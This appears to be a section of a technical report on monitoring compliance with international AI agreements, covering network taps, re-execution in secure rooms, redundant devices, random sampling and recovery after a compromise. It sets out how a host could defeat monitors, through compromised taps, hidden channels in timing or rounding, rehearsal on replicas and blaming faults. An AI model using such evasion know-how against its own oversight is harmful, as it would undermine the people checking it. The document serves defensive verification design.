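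*FPGA-Patch* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) is designed to protect FPGAs, which a network tap may use, against side-channel attacks. It generates circuits that do the same job but draw power differently, then switches between them as the chip runs. For a circuit running the AES cipher, this made a power-analysis attack take about a thousand times as much effort, while the circuit took up 14.2% more space and ran just as fast.

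If effort is measured in recordings, an attack that once needed 2,800 would need about 2.8 million. That might stop a remote attacker, but a host with a spare copy of the device and years to work could plausibly collect them. The parties would also have to check every variant, although a machine-checked proof that they all do the same thing could make this much quicker.

Some evidence suggests that systems that change can resist an attacker that uses machine learning. Help Net Security's *Moving target defense must keep cyber attackers guessing* reports that researchers at Sandia and Purdue University protected a type of data network used in military aircraft against a machine-learning algorithm when they applied the technique correctly. All these methods change only details within the approved design, so the parties could approve them once, but the methods can only supplement a new design,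 not replace it.

### Replacing only part of a device

Swappable modules would let the parties replace the flawed part of a device and keep the rest. If a new module took one year to approve and stayed in service for another, its exposure period would be two years. A fast adversary would have a 63% chance of finding a usable flaw in it, compared with 92% for a whole design that took four years to approve. A smaller module might also contain fewer flaws, which would lower the chance further.

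Modules also help with random selection. MacArthur and colleagues describe a neutron detector made of six separate slabs. The parties could make extra slabs instead of extra detectors, and the monitoring party could more easily take one home. MacArthur and colleagues warn against making modules too small, because small parts are harder to track during random selection.

The connections between modules have to stay the same, or replacing one would mean changing the others. A flaw in how the modules communicate would therefore remain after every replacement. Reviewers would also have to check that a new module could not misuse the old ones, so a year may not be enough.

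### Keeping an approved design in reserve

The parties could also approve a second design and keep it in reserve until they need it. Jones and colleagues list "reserve for recovery" among the main kinds of moving-target defence. Suppose that once a decade, on average, somebody reports a flaw that only a new design can fix. If the parties had to start a four-year approval after each report, they would rely on a device with a known flaw about a third of the time. If they always had an approved reserve design ready and could install it within three months, that share would fall to about 2.5%.

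A reserve design would help only with flaws that the monitoring party knows about. If the host found a flaw and kept it secret, the monitoring party would have no reason to switch. The reserve would also have to use different parts, since a flaw in a shared processor or cryptographic library could defeat both designs.

The reserve that Jones and colleagues have in mind works because the defender keeps it from the attacker, but the host has access to a jointly approved design because it helps review it. After four years of approval and six in storage, even a slow adversary would have a 39% chance of having found a usable flaw in the design, and a fast one would have about a 99% chance.

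The parties could reduce this problem by preparing inspection tools and test methods in advance while leaving parts of the reserve design open. Sharing these methods would give the host much less to attack than sharing a finished circuit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI agreements, makes a related case for early development of secure and affordable ways to verify hardware. It also recommends building a partial verification system that governments could complete quickly once they had the political will.

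An agreement could obtain a reserve design by setting one list of requirements and paying two teams to meet it with different parts. Something similar happened when the IAEA sought a new seal. The agency published about 40 requirements in mid-2020, and it developed its own replacement seal while Sandia was developing the Puck, which works differently.

### New designs bring new flaws

The Puck also shows a risk of adopting new designs. Inspectors know how a familiar design ages, even if it has known weaknesses, but a new one can deteriorate in ways they don't expect. The Puck is a clear plastic case full of coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. The team built 83 for a round of tests. One darkened without any tampering, and four more darkened when the team inserted the wire that holds the seal in place. The researchers later found that the soft plugs around the wire were deteriorating.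 After three or four months at room temperature, an untouched seal could look dark enough to suggest tampering, which could lead to a false accusation under a treaty.

Software has the same problem. Todd Austin, who led the Morpheus project, said that "as long as there is new code, there will be new bugs". Frequently redesigning a small device could undo the benefit of reviewing it thoroughly. If each new design starts with five usable flaws and reviewers have a 99% chance of finding each one, a design has a 95% chance of entering service with none. The chance that ten designs in a row all do so is 61%.

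Reviewers can reduce the number of flaws by working with the designers from the start. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* describes a seal developed this way for the IAEA, but notes that early involvement costs more and delays deployment. A yearly schedule would leave little time for such delays.

Old designs also create work after their replacements arrive. The IAEA's surveillance review software has to play recordings from both an older type of camera and a newer one, according to *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*. The program it replaced had been in use for more than two decades and was becoming hard to maintain. If a treaty changed designs every year, the monitoring party would need software for many generations of device, and a flaw in that software could help a host as much as a flaw in the device.

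Reviewers check new designs with the latest AI tools, but they can also run those tools on the old design every year, at much lower cost than approving a new one. For a simple network tap, the parties could therefore replace units regularly, repeat the search for flaws on a schedule, and switch to the reserve design only if the search found a flaw they could not safely patch. This would not work as well for the clusters that re-run AI computations, because each search would probably find flaws.

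## Designing for monitors that may already be compromised

Review, patching and replacement all make it harder for a host to defeat a monitoring device, but a device with a lot of software remains at high risk over ten years of service. Designers of an assume-breach system expect some devices to be compromised and arrange the others so that the system still detects cheating. No single device then has to stay secure for its whole service life, so a slow approval cycle matters less.

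### A cheater that has to stay hidden

This approach depends on an opponent that fears exposure. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced the term "covert adversary" for a party that will break the rules in any way it can but does not want to be caught. Cryptographers had mostly designed for either semi-honest parties, which follow the rules but study what they receive, or malicious ones, which will do anything. Protection against malicious parties was usually too slow to use in practice. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fell in between, because they could not risk the embarrassment of exposure.

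Their definition guarantees a minimum chance of detecting cheating, which they call the deterrence factor. One of their protocols achieves this much as random selection of monitoring equipment does. One party prepares several copies of an encrypted calculation, the other opens all but one to check them, and they use the remaining copy. If one copy in ten is false, the cheater escapes only when that copy is left unopened, so the other party catches the cheating about 90% of the time.

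Much lower chances can be enough if the host has to cheat repeatedly:

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − d)^k

Here d is the chance of detection at each attempt, and k is the number of attempts. With a 10% chance each time, a host that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of detection. An openly hostile attacker could fail many times and carry on, but a covert adversary has to stay hidden at every attempt. Cankaya gives the condition for deterrence:

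chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the host must stand to lose more than ten times what it would gain to be deterred. If the chance is 88%, the loss only has to be about 14% larger than the gain. Deterrence, like regular replacement, therefore works better against months of undeclared training than against a single smuggled file.

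The 88% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not be true. Suppose the host has found a way past every sensor it knows of, and there is a 10% chance that the monitoring party has another sensor that would detect the attempt. The host will then be caught on the first attempt or never, so its total risk after 20 attempts is still 10%. The monitoring party can make the attempts more independent by randomly changing what it checks and how.

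### How Cankaya's system would work

Cankaya's 2026 draft applies this idea to AI data centres, using mostly existing parts so that states could deploy the system quickly. It separates collecting evidence from judging it:

1. **Capture.** Network taps with fixed logic turn the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers into hashes, without interpreting it. They send no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
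2. **Commitment.** The hashes leave through an optical fibre. A splitter copies the signal, so both parties receive and store the same hashes. The host recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. **Declaration.** The host keeps the original data and lists what work each group of hashes represents.
4. **Challenge.** Later, the monitoring party selects hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a secure room in the host's building. The host must supply the matching data.
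5. **Re-execution.** The room contains at least three sets of computers, one that the host trusts, one that the monitoring party trusts, and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation, and looks for violations, such as the use of an unapproved model.
6. **Comparison.** Nothing leaves the room unless the computers agree.
7. **Release.** The host's equipment receives the result and retransmits it, removing any message hidden in the light or timing of the original signal. A splitter sends a copy back to the computer that produced the result, which checks that the host has not altered it.

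A host that cannot produce matching data fails the challenge outright. The parties investigate if the repeated computation gives a different answer or if the computers' results differ from one another.

Both parties would inspect the enclosures and the passive optical parts, and guards, cameras and sensors would watch the site. The one-way link would be simple to inspect, because the sending end could have a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end the reverse.

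| Compromised part | What an adversary could attempt | What should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap, compromised by the host | Omit or falsify hashes | Gaps in the record, disagreement with a tap from another supplier, or traffic that no declared work explains |
| Network tap, compromised by the monitoring party | Send out the host's secrets | The host's recalculation of the hashes |
| One party's computers in the secure room | Approve a false record | The other parties' computers |
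| The host's retransmission equipment | Change or drop a result | The copy that returns to the sender |

Cankaya would make the computers in the secure room easier to protect by dividing each set in two. A fast, untrusted "executor" would repeat the computation, while a small, trusted "instructor" would control what it runs and compare its answer with the host's claim. The executor would never receive the claimed answer, so it could not copy it. This works only if the host has no other way to give a compromised executor the answer, such as hiding it in the data to process.

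The instructor could be small enough to review thoroughly. In TrustGuard, an earlier research design that Cankaya cites, a "sentry" checks a complex processor's work before any result leaves the machine. The prototype sentry had 3,543 lines of hardware code. If it had as many flaws per line as people confirmed in curl in 2026, it would contain one or two flaws.

Re-execution also requires the host to log details that people normally ignore, including the chip model, software versions and number of requests processed together, so that other computers can reproduce its answers exactly. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of the additions can slightly change the answer. If the answers didn't match exactly, honest work could cause false alarms, and a host could hide messages in the small differences.

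This proposal is untested. Cankaya calls it a working draft, invites experts to find its mistakes, and leaves open how to power the devices. Nobody has built the complete system or paid skilled attackers to try to defeat it.

### Six layers of evidence

Cankaya's system relies mainly on network taps and re-execution. Baker and colleagues would add other kinds of evidence, in six layers that they consider largely independent. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance without the others.

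| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The monitoring party may not trust the supplier, and many hardware flaws are permanent |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips or servers | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals, compared with declared work | Estimates are imprecise, so small violations could go unnoticed |
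| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states have trouble checking the findings |

A firmware flaw would not defeat the last three layers, which depend on people. These layers can also reveal an attack on the other three, because somebody has to find the flaw, tamper with the equipment or approve the plan. Many people can work on a single AI model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees make regular private visits to an office that the monitoring party secures. If everyone goes, a visit does not identify anyone as an informant.

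AI could weaken this protection. Baker and colleagues note that automation may reduce the number of people needed for AI development. It may do the same for attacks on monitoring devices, since a state that uses AI to search firmware for flaws needs fewer accomplices who might talk.

More layers help only if they cover the host's easiest way to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, confirming that it followed the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. A host needs to defeat only one. If the monitoring party had a 95% chance of detecting a violation in each of the first three tasks but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheater would build a hidden data centre, however many taps were added to the known sites.

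Layers can also share a weak point. The network taps and analogue sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect. If the parties used the same computers for both, a flaw in them could defeat both layers.

### When redundant devices share a flaw

In the constant-rate model, a slow adversary has about a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in a device during 14 years of exposure. If the host must defeat three such devices and their flaws are independent, its chance of defeating all three is about 12.5%.

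Now suppose that 30 of those 50 percentage points come from a flaw that all the devices share, perhaps in a common library. The chance of defeating them all is then:

s + (1 − s) × q^n

Here s is the chance that the adversary finds a shared flaw, n is the number of devices, and q is the chance that it finds a separate flaw in any one device when there is no shared one. If s is 30%, q must be about 29% for each device to have a 50% chance of failure overall. The chance that all three devices fail is then about 32%.

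| Number of devices | Chance that all fail, independent flaws | Chance that all fail, with a 30% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

Adding devices can never bring the chance that all of them fail below 30%, so money for a fourth device would be better spent on removing what the first three have in common. Redundancy also does little when each device is almost certain to fail. The fast adversary has a 99.9% chance of defeating each device, so it would defeat three independent devices 99.7% of the time.

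These figures apply when the system accepts a result only if every device agrees. If a majority of the three were enough, the host would need to defeat only two, and with independent flaws its chance of doing so would be 50%, the same as with one device.

Requiring agreement also has a drawback, because one compromised device can block every result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how two earlier systems handled disagreements. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and a lasting difference between them disconnected the system so that backup procedures could take over. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. The closest equivalent for an AI treaty might be to pause the monitored work, which an honest host would resent if the monitoring equipment were at fault.

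The comparison itself also needs protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests passing everything through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so the paper suggests putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Cankaya avoids a shared comparison device by giving both sides a copy of the signal, so that each can make the comparison on its own equipment.

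### Independent teams that make the same mistakes

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested how likely different designers are to make the same mistake. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and each had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases.

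Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been only about 127 such cases if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so one bad course cannot fully explain them. For example, several students overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points were in a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. These shared faults occurred even though the programs were simple, at only 327 to 1,004 lines long.

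Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application, and that using several versions can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment and supports both the warning and the caution. AI agents using models from several companies wrote the program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

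Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of agents from different companies.

Even so, combining programs helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the unusual mistakes but not the common ones.

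A random test would rarely trigger a shared mistake that affects 419 cases in a million, but a treaty host that knows about the mistake can supply one of those cases whenever it wants. The parties should therefore care more about whether any input can make their devices fail together than about how often that happens.

Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that devices fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. If two devices each fail once in a million cases and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion cases, and confirming this would take trillions of tests.

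The parties can reduce the overlap by using different suppliers, processors, programming tools and AI models. They cannot eliminate it, because the devices must follow the same specification to give matching results. A mistake in that specification would appear in every device, even one whose software had a machine-checked proof.

### What random sampling can show

Nobody could repeat all the work in a large data centre, but a random sample can limit how much of it breaks the rules. If a fraction p of the work is in violation and inspectors check n randomly chosen pieces, then:

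chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors find no violations in n checks, they can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 3/n of the work. This limit is about 3% after 100 clean checks and 0.1% after 3,000. It does not depend on the total amount of work, so a larger data centre does not need a larger sample.

Commitments make the sample fair by requiring the host to lock in its records before it learns which ones the monitoring party will choose. The host therefore cannot prepare honest answers for only those records.

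Cankaya applies the rule to a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Each check is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a host prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private data. With current methods and a medium-sized model, one chip can prove about 108 requests a day. A hundred chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, could therefore limit violations to 0.028% of each day's requests.

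Even 0.028% of 17 billion requests is nearly 5 million. A hidden training run might need far more computing than those requests use, while a host using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose might need far less. The parties would have to decide how many violations matter before choosing the sample size.

The rule also assumes that the checking device detects every violation it examines. If it detects only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the host has compromised the device so that it passes everything, even a million clean results are no evidence of compliance.

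Suppose the monitoring party thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is cheating in 1% of its work, and a 10% chance that a cheating host has also compromised the checking device. After 1,000 clean checks, the chance that the host is cheating is still about 1.1%. Another 9,000 clean checks would barely change this, because nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the case in which the device is compromised. Adding a second device with an independent 10% chance of compromise would lower the chance of cheating to about 0.1%.

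Zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of this doubt, because the monitoring party could check them on computers in its own country, out of the host's reach. But neither proofs nor samples cover work that the host keeps out of the record by defeating the taps or using a hidden data centre.

### Rehearsal, false alarms and blame

Rehearsing on a replica makes cheating less risky for the host. If rehearsal lowers the chance of detection from 10% to 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one detection in 20 attempts falls from 88% to 18%. But the host cannot learn from a replica which records the monitoring party will select, what the monitoring party's intelligence agencies know, or which new tests it will run on old records. The monitoring party should rely most on these parts of the system against a patient host.

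Even if an attack sets off an alarm, the host may be able to blame an innocent fault, since a hash mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug, or a stray particle that flipped a bit. Suppose an honest system produces an average of ten unexplained alarms a year. Chance alone could easily make that six one year and fourteen the next. Twenty attempts at cheating, each with a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, would add about two alarms, too few to stand out from the normal variation.

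Deterrence depends on the chance that an alarm leads to blame. If investigators can identify the cause of only 30% of the alarms that cheating produces, a 10% chance of an alarm becomes a 3% chance of exposure, and the chance of being exposed at least once in 20 attempts falls from 88% to 46%. Reducing ordinary faults therefore improves security as well as convenience.

Treating every fault as cheating would be worse, because the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. Nuclear inspectors already allow for gaps. The US research institute FDD (2017) explains that a missed IAEA inspection goal is not in itself evidence that a state has diverted nuclear material.

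Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly serious responses. The monitoring party could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, seek a temporary pause in the use of the computers, and finally impose partial penalties. An innocent state could tolerate the early steps, which makes it easier for the monitoring party to follow up on weak evidence.

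Investigators may also need to know whether a company acted alone or with its government's help. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that reports promptly is less likely to be an accomplice, while one that misses an obvious violation would be suspect.

Convincing other countries is a separate problem. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in Aumann and Lindell's original model, an honest party can detect cheating but cannot prove it to anyone else. Later protocols produce evidence that a third party can check. A tap's signed hashes could serve a similar purpose, since anyone could check whether the host's data matched them. The host could still claim that the tap was faulty or that the monitoring party had tampered with it.

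### Secrets that cannot be recalled

The monitoring party is a covert adversary too, because it might use the equipment to steal the host's models. Detection protects the host less well than it protects the monitoring party, because a forbidden training run can be stopped once it is discovered, but the theft of a model can't be undone.

Aumann and Lindell recognized this problem, and their definition has a weaker version, in which a cheater learns the other party's secrets even when caught, and a stricter one, in which it learns them only if it escapes detection. Cankaya's secure room is closer to the stricter version, because the computers compare results before anything leaves the room. The taps are closer to the weaker version, because their hashes go out before the host recalculates them. If the parties held each hash until the host had confirmed it, a compromised tap could not send out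 stolen data in place of a hash.

A comparison can leak information even when it works. A compromised computer in the secure room could deliberately give a wrong answer, blocking the result and sending the monitoring party a one-bit signal. Cankaya proposes a limit on the number of such faults. The limit should also depend on how many results the room produces, because a computer that can choose which one of 1,024 results to block can convey ten bits with a single fault.

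The acceptable amount of leakage depends on who is cheating. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit a host's hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a host would need about 250 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, although it could send about 11 megabytes of text a day. A monitoring party with the same channel could steal a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. The secure room therefore needs much stronger shielding than the data centre around it. The room may occupy only three server racks, which makes the shielding more affordable.

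### Recovering after a compromise

If the parties discover that a device was compromised, they have to work out which of its past reports they can still believe. The IAEA faces a similar problem when a seal breaks or a camera fails. It uses seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge", meaning confidence that nobody has moved or changed the nuclear material since inspectors last measured it. Nuclear Engineering International explains that this lets inspectors repeat their measurements less often. If the agency loses that continuity, it has to measure the material again.

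Inspectors can measure plutonium again if they doubt an earlier result, but they can recheck a computation only if someone recorded it. In Cankaya's system, that record consists of the stored commitments and the host's original data. If the computers in the secure room were compromised but the taps were sound, the parties could install clean computers and check a new random sample of the old records. By the sampling rule, 3,000 checks that found no violations would bound violations at 0.1% of the recorded work, whether the period in doubt lasted a week or five years.

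The monitoring party can also re-examine old records with better software as it becomes available, even if there is no sign of a compromise. A host that cheats today would therefore have to deceive tools that do not exist yet. This partly reverses the usual disadvantage of slow approval, which is that attackers' tools improve while the device stays the same.

If each of the 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example took up four kilobytes, the host would have to keep about 25 petabytes of requests for each year, and other traffic could make the total many times larger. The host could save space by keeping only what it needs to reproduce the traffic exactly. The hash method must also remain secure, or the host could substitute false data that match an old hash. If a method began to look weak, the parties could commit to the old records again with a stronger one before anybody broke it.

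How far back the records are in doubt depends on the kind of compromise. If someone tampered with a single device, its records are in doubt from the last inspection that would have revealed the tampering. If the flaw was in the design, records may be in doubt from the day the first device entered service. The parties would then also need to patch or replace the design, or later records would be in doubt too.

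A compromised tap is harder to recover from, because the commitments may be false or incomplete. The monitoring party would have to compare them with evidence that did not pass through the tap, such as power readings, records from a tap with a different design, and interviews with staff. If this evidence covered only part of the period, the rest would remain unverified.

The parties could at least restart the AI servers from a known state. Cankaya describes a way to confirm that a computer's memory contains nothing useful by filling it with random data, then demanding randomly chosen pieces of that data too quickly for the computer to fetch them from elsewhere. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. It would remove a forbidden model from those machines, but not a copy that the host had already moved to another building.
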